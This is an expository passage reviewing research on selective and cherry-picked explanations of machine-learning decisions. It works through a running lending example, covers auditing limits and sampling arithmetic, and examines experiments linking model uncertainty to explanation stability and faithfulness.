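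Their analysis assumes that the company explains every decision, so explaining only some makes checking harder. Exposing the bouncer's lie requires one member of an incoherent pair to have an explanation and the other to report their features and outcome. If the lender explained a random 5 percent of decisions, about 10 percent of incoherent pairs would include at least one explanation, and one pair in 400 would include two.

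An explain-when-uncertain rule can do worse than this. Suppose two applicants differ only in a protected trait, and the model gives one a 0.95 probability of default and the other 0.05. The trait has greatly changed the prediction, but the model is confident about both applicants, so neither gets an explanation. A rule that explains every refusal would give the refused applicant a stated reason, which the accepted applicant's file could contradict, although the accepted applicant has little incentive to come forward. People can also compare decisions without explanations, as Le Merrer and Trédan did in their experiment. They could find that the lender treats similar people differently, but they would have no stated reason to disprove.

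Pooling many explanations is hard even without selection. In *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024) study an auditor who sees a random set of decisions, each with an explanation that holds for some region of similar cases. The auditor checks an explanation by testing whether it predicts the decisions for other people in its region. They prove that the number of cases needed grows roughly as 1/*λ*, where *λ* is the share of the population in the smallest region. Among the lender's 100,000 decisions, an explanation that covers one applicant in 10,000 can be tested against about ten others, while one that covers one in a million usually can't be tested against any.

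Regions can be far smaller than that when there are many features. In an example that Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg constructed, a simple linear explanation with *d* features is either wrong for at least a sixth of its region or covers at most 3<sup>1−*d*</sup> of the population. With 12 features, that limit is one person in 177,147. Their framework applies to LIME but not to SHAP, which doesn't define a region.

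The assumption that the auditor's cases are random fails when only selected decisions are explained. If only the 5,000 people with explanations pool their files, a region covering one in 10,000 such people will contain another member of the pool about half the time at best. An auditor who has all 100,000 decisions can test those 5,000 explanations more thoroughly, but the result applies only to uncertain cases and doesn't show how good explanations of confident decisions would have been.

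*XAudit* (2022) gives more reason to think explanations can help an auditor who queries a model. Its worst-case results are also discouraging, but in its experiments explanations considerably reduced the average number of queries an audit needed. An auditor loses that advantage wherever the lender provides no explanation.

### Cherry-picked explanations

A company can also mislead people with true explanations. Many different changes might have reversed a refusal, and the company can choose which one to report. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (Hinns, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Alice, whose loan application Bob's model has refused. Bob tells her she would have succeeded if she had earned 10,000 more and worked two more years. He doesn't tell her that she would also have succeeded if she had been male. Bob has said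 he prefers explanations that change fewer features, and by that standard he should have reported the one about gender.

To define cherry-picking, Hinns and colleagues start with the set of models *F* and explanation methods *A* that the company uses. Together these produce a set of possible counterfactuals for applicant *x*,

$$E_{F,A}(x) = \{A_f(x) : f \in F,\ A \in A\}$$

where *A<sub>f</sub>*(*x*) is the explanation that one method gives for one model. The company also has a rule for ranking them, such as preferring the fewest changes, with a fixed way to break ties. An explanation is cherry-picked if it isn't ranked first. This makes cherry-picking a departure from the company's own standard, so the definition doesn't settle whether the standard itself is a good one.

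An auditor can apply the definition only if the company discloses its real procedure. Hinns and colleagues tested an auditor who had the model, the method and a stated ranking rule, while the explainer secretly avoided any counterfactual that changed sex, relationship or marital status. The auditor could catch the explainer by rerunning the procedure when the stated rule was to prefer the smallest overall change. With a rule to change the fewest features, the auditor found nothing in the first ten cases because the chosen explanations tied with the best ones, but in eight of the first 100 cases the explainer had passed over a better explanation.

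For an auditor with less access, unusually poor explanations are not a reliable sign that sensitive features were avoided, because the usual methods search at random and their results vary from run to run. Hinns and colleagues compared 100 pairs of runs. Both runs in a pair used the same random seeds, but only one avoided the sensitive features. In 25 pairs, the run that avoided them needed fewer changes on average, so its explanations looked better.

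An auditor who sees only the explanations can almost never detect cherry-picking. One exception is when the auditor knows the company uses a simple kind of model. For example, if the explanations imply that a higher income helps women and hurts men, they can't all come from a linear model that adds separate scores for income and gender.

Even full access leaves a gap, which Hinns and colleagues call omittance. A company can generate many explanations, choose one it likes, and then disclose a reasonable-looking rule that ranks it first. Rerunning the disclosed procedure would reproduce this explanation but would not reveal the ones the company left out. Hinns and colleagues recommend that companies fix their random seeds and computing budgets in advance, and that each industry agree on standard procedures. *Adversarial Multiplicity* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about companies that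 train many models and disclose only the most convenient one. Retraining that model from the same code and data would not expose the choice, but auditors could compare the choice with a search plan the company had registered beforehand.

With selective explanation, the company also decides which cases to explain. Whoever runs a model can influence its stated uncertainty, and therefore which cases an uncertainty rule selects.

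### Sampling the unexplained decisions

The lender can address much of this by explaining a random sample of the decisions its rule skipped. Every skipped decision then has the same chance of being selected, however confident the model was.

Suppose that a fault affects a share *p* of the skipped decisions. One randomly chosen decision misses it with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* decisions all miss it with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. To meet the fault at least once with 95 percent probability, the lender needs (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> ≤ 0.05. Taking logarithms and dividing by ln(1 − *p*), which is negative and so reverses the inequality, gives

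$$n \ge \frac{\ln(0.05)}{\ln(1-p)}$$

For small *p* this is about 3/*p*. The required sample is 299 explanations for a fault in 1 percent of the skipped decisions and 2,995 for a fault in 0.1 percent. Each explanation takes 5,000 model runs, so the smaller sample adds about 1.5 million runs to the 30 million that the selective system already uses. The larger one adds about 15 million, a 50 percent increase.

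The same formula explains why the auditor in the cherry-picking test found nothing in ten cases. If 8 percent of explanations are detectably cherry-picked, ten random cases will all look clean 43 percent of the time. The auditor would need 36 cases to have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one cherry-picked explanation.

If a sample of 299 explanations shows no sign of the fault, the lender can be 95 percent confident that it affects less than 1 percent of the skipped decisions, which could still be almost 950 people.

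This reasoning assumes that a reviewer who sees the fault will recognise it. If reviewers recognise it only 30 percent of the time, the lender has to replace *p* with 0.3*p*, which more than triples the sample it needs.

| Share of skipped decisions with the fault | People affected, of 95,000 | Sample if reviewers always recognise it | Sample if they recognise it 30% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
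| 10% | 9,500 | 29 | 99 |
| 1% | 950 | 299 | 998 |
| 0.1% | 95 | 2,995 | 9,985 |

The last column is calculated as if each failure to recognise the fault were independent of the others. But a reviewer who doesn't know that a postcode stands in for ethnicity will miss the fault every time, however large the sample. A single case may also look harmless, since there can be ordinary reasons for a postcode to count against someone, so a reviewer may need to see the fault more than once. To have a 95 percent chance of seeing a 1 percent fault at least twice, the lender needs 473 explanations.

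*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of errors in US food-assistance payments, shows how reviewing unflagged cases can compensate for what a selection rule misses. When AI flagged only 60 percent of the errors it could detect, 17 jurisdictions met their target by reviewing flagged cases alone, and 25 met it by adding ordinary review of the others. Reviewers' failures to correct flagged errors hurt the combined approach more than the AI's failures to flag errors did, because flagged cases got no further review, while errors in unflagged cases could still be caught.

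A simple random sample is inefficient for finding faults that affect a small group. If the model wrongly refuses half of the 200 applicants from one small community, the fault affects only about 0.1 percent of skipped decisions, and the lender needs around 2,800 explanations to be likely to see a case of it. Five random explanations are enough if they all come from that community. However, the lender has to suspect that the group is affected before it can sample it separately, and methods for finding unknown unknowns can help identify such groups.

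Sampling works best for a lender that wants to find its own faults. A dishonest lender could explain the sampled decisions with a substitute model, as in the bouncer problem, or choose the sample to suit itself. An outside auditor could draw the sample instead, but would still need access to the model to check the explanations. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg likewise conclude that auditors need access to more than decisions and explanations.

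A sample also gives no reasons to the people outside it. If a lender explains 299 of 95,000 skipped decisions, 94,701 applicants still have no explanation. If one of the 299 exposes a fault, the lender can correct the model for future applicants, but people already refused because of that fault benefit only if the lender reconsiders their cases.

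## Experiments on whether uncertainty predicts a reliable explanation

An explain-when-certain rule makes sense only if explanations of uncertain decisions are less reliable. Mikriukov and colleagues ran the most direct test. They added noise to cases, explained them again, and found that the explanations usually changed most where epistemic uncertainty was high, though the effect was much larger on some datasets than on others. There is weaker evidence that explanations of uncertain cases are also less faithful.

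### Adding noise to the inputs

The experiments used four public datasets: wines rated as low or high quality, seven varieties of dry bean, two varieties of rice, and proteins from *E. coli* bacteria classified by their location in the cell. The protein dataset has only 51 test cases, while the others have between 572 and 2,042. On each dataset, Mikriukov and colleagues trained a logistic regression, a random forest, a neural network and two boosted tree models. They explained the predictions with SHAP, LIME and methods that use gradients, which measure how fast the output changes as each input changes.

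The researchers altered the inputs by adding random noise, replacing some values with the median, or swapping values between cases. For the neural network they also used adversarial attacks, which are small changes designed to disrupt a prediction. They applied each alteration at three to seven strengths. At each strength they averaged the uncertainty and the stability over up to 100 cases, then computed Spearman's rank correlation between the two sets of averages, which compares only the order of the values and runs from −1 to 1. Nearly every combination of dataset, model and method gave a strongly negative correlation, which they define as below −0.6. The correlations were weaker for the protein data and when values were swapped between cases, and they were stronger with SHAP than with LIME.

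These main correlations are weaker evidence than they seem, because each compares a few noise levels rather than individual cases. More noise raises uncertainty and also disturbs explanations, so average uncertainty will rise as average explanation stability falls, even if uncertainty does not predict which cases have unstable explanations. An example with two invented applicants shows how this can happen.

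| | Uncertainty, weak noise | Stability, weak noise | Uncertainty, strong noise | Stability, strong noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant A | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Applicant B | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Average | 0.15 | 0.85 | 0.35 | 0.55 |

Average uncertainty rises as average stability falls, so the correlation across the two noise levels is −1. But at each level, the applicant with the more uncertain prediction has the more stable explanation, so a lender that withheld explanations when predictions were uncertain would withhold the more stable one.

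The test on images has the same weakness. Mikriukov and colleagues trained a neural network to tell healthy tomato leaves from leaves with two diseases, and compared heat maps of the pixels that mattered before and after adding noise. Across seven noise levels and 100 photographs, the correlation was exactly −1. They also show a few individual leaves. On those with low uncertainty, the maps highlighted leaf veins or diseased patches and kept much of their structure under the strongest noise (similarity above 0.47, where 1 means identical). On those with high uncertainty, the maps were diffuse even without noise, and similarity fell to about 0.3. These examples are suggestive but too few to support a firm conclusion.

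Mikriukov and colleagues also compared individual cases, using the random forest. They measured the uncertainty of each test case before adding any noise, split the cases into three equal groups by uncertainty, and drew 50 from each. They then added noise ten times at each of three strengths and compared the SHAP rankings. On the wine, bean and rice data, at every strength, explanations were most stable in the low-uncertainty group, somewhat less stable in the medium group, and far less stable in the high group. Noise can't have produced this pattern by raising uncertainty, because they measured uncertainty beforehand and compared the groups at the same noise strength. This is the best evidence that epistemic uncertainty predicts stability, although it covers only one kind of model and one explanation method.

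### Withholding the uncertain half

To test the effect of an uncertainty threshold, Mikriukov and colleagues added noise at ten strengths to 500 test cases per dataset, producing 5,000 noisy cases for each. They called an explanation stable if its Kendall's τ was at least 0.7, meaning that about 85 percent or more of feature pairs kept their order. When they withheld explanations for the most uncertain half of the cases, 73.5 percent of the remaining explanations were stable for wine, 99.6 percent for beans and 100 percent for rice.

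Those figures mean little without knowing how many explanations were stable to begin with. The same results include recall, the share of all stable explanations that the rule keeps, and this is enough to work out the base rate:

$$\text{share stable overall} = \frac{\text{share stable among those kept} \times \text{share kept}}{\text{recall}}$$

For wine, this gives 0.735 × 0.5 / 0.570, or about 64 percent. The share of stable explanations among those withheld follows by subtraction.

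| Dataset | Stable overall | Stable among the half kept | Stable among the half withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wine | 64% | 73.5% | 55% |
| Beans | 81% | 99.6% | 63% |
| Rice | 88% | 100% | 75% |

The rule removed almost every unstable explanation for beans and rice, but only some for wine. On all three datasets, most of the explanations it withheld would have been stable.

When a rule withholds fewer explanations, a smaller share of those it withholds are stable, at least where uncertainty is informative. If it withholds only the most uncertain tenth of the bean explanations, about nine in ten of those withheld are unstable. For wine, about 62 percent of the explanations in the most uncertain tenth are stable, close to the 64 percent overall. A lender with data like the wine data would gain almost nothing from the same rule.

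Mikriukov and colleagues suggest predicting this by dividing the standard deviation of the uncertainty by its mean. If all cases are about equally uncertain, no threshold can separate them well. For the random forest, the ratio was 0.50 for wine, 1.44 for rice and 1.57 for beans. The researchers attribute the low ratio for wine to its subjective quality ratings. Loan data may well resemble the wine data more than the bean data, since similar applicants sometimes repay and sometimes default, but the lender could check by computing the ratio.

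The 5,000 cases also mix ten noise strengths, and the uncertainty comes from the noisy inputs. Part of the rule's success may therefore come from separating noisier copies from cleaner ones. That would be more useful to a lender whose application data vary in quality than to one whose data are uniformly clean.

The results depend on the model and the explanation method too. The next table gives the average stability of the explanations that remain.

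| Dataset | Random forest with TreeSHAP: none withheld | Half withheld | 70% withheld | Neural network with LIME: none withheld | Half withheld | 70% withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wine | 0.740 | 0.777 | 0.797 | 0.747 | 0.725 | 0.722 |
| Beans | 0.821 | 0.937 | 0.959 | 0.635 | 0.692 | 0.712 |
| Rice | 0.879 | 0.965 | 0.976 | 0.751 | 0.811 | 0.828 |

For wine with LIME, stability fell slightly as more explanations were withheld. With 30 percent withheld, the remaining explanations averaged 0.729, which implies that the withheld ones averaged about 0.79. The rule was therefore removing explanations that were, on average, more stable than those it kept. The difference is small compared with the spread between cases, and Mikriukov and colleagues describe the stability here as nearly constant. The result is still awkward for them, because LIME is the method whose computing time gives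 the lender a reason to be selective. The larger improvements came with TreeSHAP, which is often fast enough that the lender doesn't need to limit explanations.

### Whether the stable explanations are also faithful

A stable explanation can still contain the wrong features, so Mikriukov and colleagues ran two tests of faithfulness. In the first, they used the 50 least uncertain cases, the 50 most uncertain and 50 random ones. For each case, they replaced the top one to five features in the SHAP explanation with median values and measured how much the prediction changed. The change was much larger for the least uncertain cases. They concluded that SHAP had found the features that mattered in those cases but had often missed them in the uncertain ones.

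Another possible reason is that confident predictions have further to fall. Mikriukov and colleagues measured the change in log-odds, the logarithm of the probability divided by one minus the probability, because a very confident prediction can change a lot internally while its probability hardly moves. But log-odds distort the comparison in the other direction. Suppose two predictions have probabilities of 0.99 and 0.60, both explanations are perfect, and removing the top features takes both predictions to 0.50. The first falls by 4.6 in log-odds and the second by 0.41. The test squares these changes, so the confident prediction scores about 130 times higher with an equally good explanation.

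The groups are very likely to differ in confidence. If an ensemble's average probability is 0.99, the variance among its members can't exceed 0.0099, but at an average of 0.50 it can reach 0.25. The cases with the highest variance must therefore have mid-range probabilities, where there is little log-odds to lose. Mikriukov and colleagues don't report comparing cases of equal confidence or removing random features from each group as a control, one of which would be needed to separate the two explanations for the result.

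*Normalized AOPC* (Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues, 2024) showed that this problem affects feature-removal tests in general. One example has two models that each add up four weighted features and output 1. The weights are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 in the first model, and 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 and 0 in the second. Removing the features in order of importance and averaging the drop in output over the four steps gives a score of 0.75 for the first model and 0.90 for the second. Both explanations are exactly right, and the second scores better only because its model relies on fewer features.

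Their remedy is to find the highest and lowest scores that any removal order could give for that model and input, and to rescale:

$$\text{normalised score} = \frac{\text{score} - \text{lowest possible}}{\text{highest possible} - \text{lowest possible}}$$

On language models, this changed the ranking of which models had the most faithful explanations. The same correction would be easy to apply to the rice data, whose seven features allow only 5,040 removal orders. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey of attribution methods, describes another test, which compares the observed change with the change the attribution predicts. An uncertain case could then score well with a small change if the explanation had predicted a small one.

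For the second test, Mikriukov and colleagues added columns of random noise to the data, between one and ten for every real feature, and retrained the random forest. They then measured the share of each SHAP explanation's weight that fell on real features. Explanations of low-uncertainty cases concentrated on real features, while those of high-uncertainty cases put more weight on noise. They take this as evidence that the high-uncertainty explanations are less faithful.

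It could equally be evidence of the opposite. TreeSHAP computes exact SHAP values for a forest, so if an explanation gives weight to a noise column, the forest probably used that column. The explanation then accurately describes a badly grounded prediction. A reviewer at the lender would want to know that the model had refused someone because of random noise, and an explain-when-certain rule would tend to withhold that explanation.

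### Matching the type of explanation to the uncertainty

Zhu and colleagues tested their rule on ten small datasets with 150 to 596 cases each. The rule is to give counterfactuals where aleatoric uncertainty is high and feature attributions where it is low. The model was a nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels each case by a vote of the seven most similar training cases.

If the rule is right, higher aleatoric uncertainty should go with closer counterfactuals, which require smaller changes, and with less stable SHAP scores. Zhu and colleagues tested this with three measures of aleatoric uncertainty: how mixed the labels are among the nearest training cases, how the distances to the average case of each class compare, and the entropy of a random forest's trees. The table gives the lowest and highest correlation for each measure across the ten datasets.

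| Measure of aleatoric uncertainty | With distance to the counterfactual (should be negative) | With SHAP instability, all cases (should be positive) | With SHAP instability, after dropping the 30% with the highest epistemic uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest cases | −0.89 to −0.45 | −0.31 to 0.68 | −0.05 to 0.68 |
| Class averages | −0.73 to −0.04 | 0.05 to 0.38 | 0.06 to 0.43 |
| Random forest | −0.69 to 0.30 | 0.14 to 0.56 | 0.07 to 0.44 |

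The correlation between uncertainty and counterfactual distance depends heavily on how uncertainty is measured. On a dataset of radar signals, it was −0.61 using the nearest cases, −0.04 using class averages and 0.30 using the forest. A lender that followed the rule with the forest measure would give counterfactuals to the cases where they were furthest away. Even the correlation of −0.04 was statistically significant, so significance isn't much of a guide here.

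The strong results in the first row, which Zhu and colleagues take as a reason to prefer local measures of uncertainty, are partly due to how the explanation and the measure are defined. Their counterfactual is the nearest training case with a different label, and the first measure is high when the nearest training cases have a mix of labels. If three of an applicant's seven closest matches defaulted and four repaid, a case with the opposite outcome must be close by. The forest measure is at a disadvantage because it reflects the uncertainty of a forest, while the explanations describe the nearest-neighbour classifier.

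The last column is relevant to whether to withhold explanations when epistemic uncertainty is high. With the nearest-case measure, dropping the cases with high epistemic uncertainty strengthened the link with SHAP instability on eight of the ten datasets and left it unchanged on the other two. On a dataset of Italian wines, the link rose from −0.31 to 0.52. With the forest measure, the link got stronger on four datasets and weaker on five.

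None of this shows directly that the withheld explanations were bad. On that question, Zhu and colleagues offer curves showing how many explanations each threshold would withhold, and two examples. The first is the most uncertain case in a dataset of glass fragments. SHAP explained its classification mainly by barium content and refractive index, and on those two features the fragment lay far from all the training data. The second is the most uncertain image of a handwritten digit, for which the counterfactual made no sense. Zhu and colleagues had trained the digit network on only 2,000 of the 60,000 available images to keep it from being too accurate. Two extreme cases can't show where a threshold should go. The glass explanation also isn't clearly a failure, because a reviewer who learned that the model had relied on an extraordinary barium reading would have good reason to check it.

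### Explaining every case and improving the doubtful explanations

Monteiro Paes and colleagues give every case a quick explanation and spend extra computation only on the doubtful ones. Write *A*(*x*) for the quick explanation, *M*(*x*) for one computed by sampling, *s*(*x*) for the doubt about the quick explanation, and *t<sub>α</sub>* for the percentile threshold defined earlier. The explanation that the applicant receives is then

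$$SE(x) = \begin{cases} A(x) & \text{if } s(x) \le t_\alpha \\ \lambda(x)\,A(x) + (1-\lambda(x))\,M(x) & \text{if } s(x) > t_\alpha \end{cases}$$

They propose two ways to measure how uncertain a quick explanation is. "Deep uncertainty" is found by training the quick explainer 20 times from different random starting points and averaging the variance of their scores. If the 20 versions disagree about how much an applicant's income mattered, none of them is very trustworthy. "Learned uncertainty" is the output of one additional model, trained to predict how far the quick explanation will be from a sampled one. It requires much less computation, since the lender has to run only one extra model per applicant.

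The number *λ* controls the mixture in the second line of the formula. Suppose the correct SHAP score for income is −0.25, the quick explanation gives −0.35 and the sampled one gives −0.20. With *λ* at 0.4, the mixture is 0.4 × (−0.35) + 0.6 × (−0.20) = −0.26, which is closer to the correct score than either explanation. Mixing helps because the two methods make different errors, which partly cancel.

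To choose *λ*, Monteiro Paes and colleagues sort the calibration cases into bins by their level of doubt and fit one value per bin. They can't compare the mixture with exact SHAP values, which would take too long to compute, so they use a second sampled explanation *M′* in their place. The value that minimises the squared error in a bin is

$$\lambda = \frac{\sum \langle M - M',\; M - A \rangle}{\sum \lVert A - M \rVert^2}$$

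where the sums run over the cases in the bin and the angle brackets multiply the two lists of scores feature by feature and add up the results. If moving from *M* towards *A* also tends to move towards *M′*, then *λ* is positive and the quick explanation contributes. The lender fits these values once and looks them up for each new applicant.

The tests covered two tabular datasets and two language models. The tasks were to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year (Adult), whether an article is widely shared (News), whether a review is positive (Yelp), and whether a text is toxic (Toxigen). The next table gives the rank correlation between each kind of uncertainty and the error of the quick explanation. The last two columns, from an earlier version of the paper by Monteiro Paes and colleagues, give the average squared error for all the quick explanations and an upper limit on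 the average for the half that looked most trustworthy.

| Dataset | Correlation, deep uncertainty | Correlation, learned uncertainty | Error, all cases | Error, trusted half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.014 | 0.003 |
| News | 0.43 | 0.23 | 0.032 | 0.025 |
| Yelp | 0.55 | 0.77 | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| Toxigen | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.032 | 0.007 |

These correlations are across individual cases, so they are more informative than the ones across noise levels. Learned uncertainty worked very well for the language models but poorly for News, where the trusted half was only slightly more accurate than the rest. On Yelp, giving the extra computation to 20 percent of cases also reduced the error of the worst 5 percent of explanations by about 30 percent.

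On News and Toxigen, the sampled explanations took more computation than the quick ones but were less accurate, because they used few samples. Replacing doubtful quick explanations with sampled ones increased the average error, but mixing the two reduced it. A lender that sends its uncertain cases to a method that uses more runs should therefore check that the method is more accurate at the number of runs the lender can manage.

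All these errors measure distance from full SHAP values, and Monteiro Paes and colleagues rely on earlier user studies for the claim that SHAP values are useful. They also ran one test of model behaviour, in which they deleted the words each explanation ranked highest and checked whether the language models became less accurate. Accuracy fell further when more cases had received extra computation, so the improved explanations were better at finding words that mattered. They tested only SHAP, and did not test image models or models that generate text.

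The quick explainer also has to be trained, and retrained whenever the lender changes its model. *OperatorSHAP* (2026), which applies the same idea to models of physical systems, notes that few people outside industry need that many explanations from an unchanged model. A lender with 100,000 applicants probably does. For some models, faster mathematics removes the need to estimate which explanations are doubtful. *QuadraSHAP* (2026) covers models whose output is a product of one factor per feature. It works out beforehand how much computation will guarantee a chosen accuracy, apart from rounding errors. For a medical survival model with 396,065 features, this took 0.36 seconds per explanation, compared with 311 seconds for the exact setting.

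### When people rate the explanations

The strongest evidence against using a model's uncertainty to judge its explanations comes from *Knowing What You Cannot Explain* (Stradiotti, Teso and colleagues, 2025). The researchers asked people who play and watch football to rate explanations from a model that predicts whether a shot will become a goal. Each of 1,050 shots came with the model's probability and a SHAP explanation based on five features, such as the distance to goal. Five people rated each explanation by how well it matched their own account of the shot. The researchers then removed careless raters and explanations on which raters disagreed, leaving 718 explanations.

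Stradiotti and colleagues then tested whether different signals could rank the good explanations above the poor ones. Each score is the chance that a randomly chosen good explanation ranks above a randomly chosen poor one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The model's confidence scored 0.46. Similarity to the training data scored 0.39, so explanations of unfamiliar shots tended to get slightly better ratings. Their own method, a classifier trained on rated explanations, scored 0.64, which is better but not very good.

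They also ran simulations on five datasets, counting an explanation as good only if it was faithful, stable and plausible. On data about whether someone is asleep, confidence scored 0.24, meaning that in about three pairs out of four, the more confident prediction had the poorer explanation. Explaining only when the model was certain would therefore have made matters worse.

This doesn't refute Mikriukov and colleagues. Confidence and similarity are different from disagreement within an ensemble, and the football raters judged whether an explanation was plausible, not whether it was stable. Someone can find an explanation implausible because it accurately describes a bad reason. But the lender can't assume that people will accept an explanation whenever uncertainty is low.

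The simulations also show that withholding poor explanations could be dangerous. In COMPAS, a dataset on whether criminal defendants reoffend, an explanation counted as implausible if it gave any weight to sex or race. The trained classifier detected poor explanations almost perfectly, with a score of 0.99, so it was largely finding decisions that appeared to depend on sex or race. Stradiotti and colleagues sensibly withhold the model's decision as well and pass the case to a person. A lender that withheld only the explanation and let the decision stand would be hiding its evidence of discrimination.

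Their method doesn't save computation, because it needs the finished explanation as an input. It also uses a stability score that they calculate from ten separate explanations of the same case. At 5,000 runs each, the lender would need 50,000 runs per applicant before deciding whether to show an explanation.

### Uncertain cases need explanations most

Someone checking the lender's decisions would usually start with the uncertain ones, because they are more likely to be wrong. But Mikriukov and colleagues found explanations least stable in those cases, and both they and Zhu and colleagues would be most willing to withhold explanations there. Researchers have proposed several ways to resolve this conflict, but each works only in some circumstances.

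A lender could use a more thorough explanation method for uncertain cases. Mikriukov and colleagues propose this but didn't test it, and whether it works depends on why the explanation is unstable. LIME and Kernel SHAP draw random samples, so they can give different explanations for the same application, and drawing more samples reduces that error. But if the model responds very differently to two nearly identical applications, even perfect explanations of them will differ. The TreeSHAP results point to this second cause, since those explanations were unstable without any sampling error. The lender can tell which cause applies by explaining the same application twice. More samples should help if the two explanations differ, but won't make them stable if they match and change only when the application is slightly altered.

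The approach of Monteiro Paes and colleagues has the same limit, because it brings explanations closer to SHAP values that may themselves be unstable. Its advantage is that it measures uncertainty about the explanation directly, so a confident refusal with an uncertain explanation also gets extra computation.

Zhu and colleagues prefer to tell the user that the model lacks training for this kind of case. That is honest if it's true, and it gives a refused applicant grounds to ask for a person to review the file, but nothing to correct or improve. High uncertainty doesn't always mean missing data, however. *Abstention Spends Its Budget on Local Label Variance More Than on Novelty* (2026) examined a model that predicts the properties of molecules and ranked its cases by how readily the model would abstain. The ranking depended more on whether similar molecules had conflicting results than on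 whether a molecule was new to the model. If the lender's model behaves the same way, the lender would be telling applicants that the model was trained on too few people like them when it was trained on plenty, some of whom repaid and some of whom didn't.

The lender could instead explain the uncertainty. *Concisely Explaining the Doubt* (2026) does this for linear models that can abstain, by finding the smallest set of feature values sufficient to make the model abstain. An applicant might learn that a high income combined with a very short credit history was enough to leave the model undecided. That is more specific than saying data are lacking, and a reviewer can use it to see which parts of the file to check. It doesn't explain why the model leaned toward refusal, which the applicant will still want to know if the refusal stands.

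A reviewer may also be able to use an unstable explanation if they can see that it is unstable. Mikriukov and colleagues suggest showing the uncertainty next to each explanation. The lender could also explain ten slightly altered copies of each uncertain application. If existing debts ranked near the top every time while the other features changed places, the reviewer could put some trust in the debts' ranking and little in the rest of the explanation. Doing this for the most uncertain 5 percent of the lender's applicants would take 250 million model runs, half as many as explaining all 100,000 decisions once.

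## Experiments on which errors go unexplained

Tolay tested how many errors different selection rules leave unexplained, using models that detect attacks on internet-connected devices. The most important errors there are missed attacks, which the model labels as harmless. They raise no alert, so an analyst is unlikely to look at one unless the selection rule picks it.

The dataset, CICIoT2023, comes from a test network of 105 devices and covers 33 kinds of attack. It describes traffic using 39 features, such as packet rate. More than half of its 46.8 million records were exact duplicates, which Tolay removed so that no record would appear in both training and testing. About 3.1 million of the remaining records formed the main test set, 95 percent of them attacks. A second, balanced test set had 163,513 attacks and the same number of harmless records.

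Tolay trained a logistic regression, a single decision tree, a random forest and XGBoost. The logistic regression flagged 31 percent of harmless traffic as attacks, and the explanation experiments used only the other three models. Each of those three missed about 3 percent of the attacks in the balanced set, or between 4,500 and 5,000 attacks. The table compares the five policies on that set.

| Policy | Explains a record if its attack probability is | Explanations saved | Share of missed attacks explained |
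|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | any value | 0% | 100% |
| Predicted attacks | at least 0.50 | about 51% | 0% |
| Uncertain cases | 0.40 to 0.60 | over 99.5% | small |
| Predicted attacks and uncertain cases | at least 0.40 | 50 to 51% | small |
| Risk threshold | above 0.005 to 0.011, depending on the model | 15 to 23% | about 95% |

A system that explains only predicted attacks never explains a missed one, because the model predicted that the missed attack was harmless. Likewise, a lender that explains every refusal but no approvals never explains a loan that it should have refused.

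The policy of explaining uncertain cases failed because most missed attacks were not uncertain cases. It explained fewer than 0.5 percent of the 327,026 records, or at most 1,635. Even if all of those had been missed attacks, the policy would have explained little more than a third of the 4,531 that XGBoost missed. XGBoost therefore assigned a probability above 0.60 to the traffic being harmless for at least 64 percent of the attacks it missed.

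### Why the risk threshold was so low

Tolay set each model's risk threshold at the attack probability that 95 percent of its missed attacks in a separate validation set exceeded. The thresholds were 0.0046 for the decision tree, 0.0065 for XGBoost and 0.0106 for the random forest. A threshold has to be extremely low to include nearly all missed attacks because some are confident errors. XGBoost, for example, gave about one in twenty of its missed attacks an attack probability below 0.65 percent.

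Much harmless traffic also exceeds such a low threshold. With XGBoost, the policy explained 77 percent of the balanced set, including just over half of all harmless records. The published rates imply that it explained about 4,300 missed attacks along with about 86,000 records that XGBoost had correctly labelled harmless. An analyst reading those explanations would find about one missed attack in every 21 records, compared with about one in 37 among randomly chosen records that XGBoost had labelled harmless. The attack probability therefore helped only modestly in finding the misses.

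When the target was to explain 90 percent of missed attacks instead of 95, the saving rose a little, from 23 to 32 percent for XGBoost and from 15 to 28 percent for the decision tree.

### How the traffic and the model change the saving

On the main test set, where 95 percent of records are attacks, the risk threshold avoided only 1.7 to 2.6 percent of explanations. Explaining only the predicted attacks would have avoided about 8 percent with XGBoost, because the model correctly flagged nearly every record as an attack. If XGBoost behaved the same way on a network where 1 percent of traffic is attacks, explaining only predicted attacks would mean explaining 1.4 percent of records, while the risk threshold would require explanations for 54 percent.

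The choice of model affected computing time far more than the choice of policy did. TreeSHAP took 701 seconds to explain 5,000 records for the random forest, 5.6 seconds for the decision tree and 1.5 seconds for XGBoost. Tolay projects from these times that explaining the whole main test set would take 120 hours for the forest and 15 minutes for XGBoost, so the risk threshold would save about three hours with the forest and 24 seconds with XGBoost. However, the forest raised half as many false alarms as XGBoost, and its explanations were more stable.

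These results come from one test-network dataset and one yes-or-no task, and Tolay trained each model only once. The timings come from an ordinary computer and cover only TreeSHAP. No analyst read the explanations, so explaining a missed attack would not necessarily have led anyone to catch it. Tolay tested the explanations' stability by slightly altering 100 records, and for all three models the feature scores shifted more for attacks than for harmless traffic. That sample contained only three missed attacks per model, too few to show how good the explanations of errors were.

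### Fast decision models and their confidence scores

Some recent language models answer a fixed question by returning a probability for each allowed option, without writing any text. They are used, for example, to moderate content and to decide whether a case needs a person. Since they give no reasoning, any explanation has to come from a separate method. Delaunay (2026), in *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?*, audited seven of these models on five sets of 300 cases.

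Each answer comes with a confidence score, but the score contains no information beyond the probabilities. The software that runs the models calculates it from the highest probability and the number of options, *K*:

$$c = \frac{p_{\max} - 1/K}{1 - 1/K}$$

If the three options have probabilities of 0.896, 0.061 and 0.043, the confidence is 0.844. An earlier version of the software used a formula based on entropy, which gives 0.632 for the same answer. A system that explained answers with a confidence below 0.80 would have explained this answer before the update but not after it, although the model had not changed.

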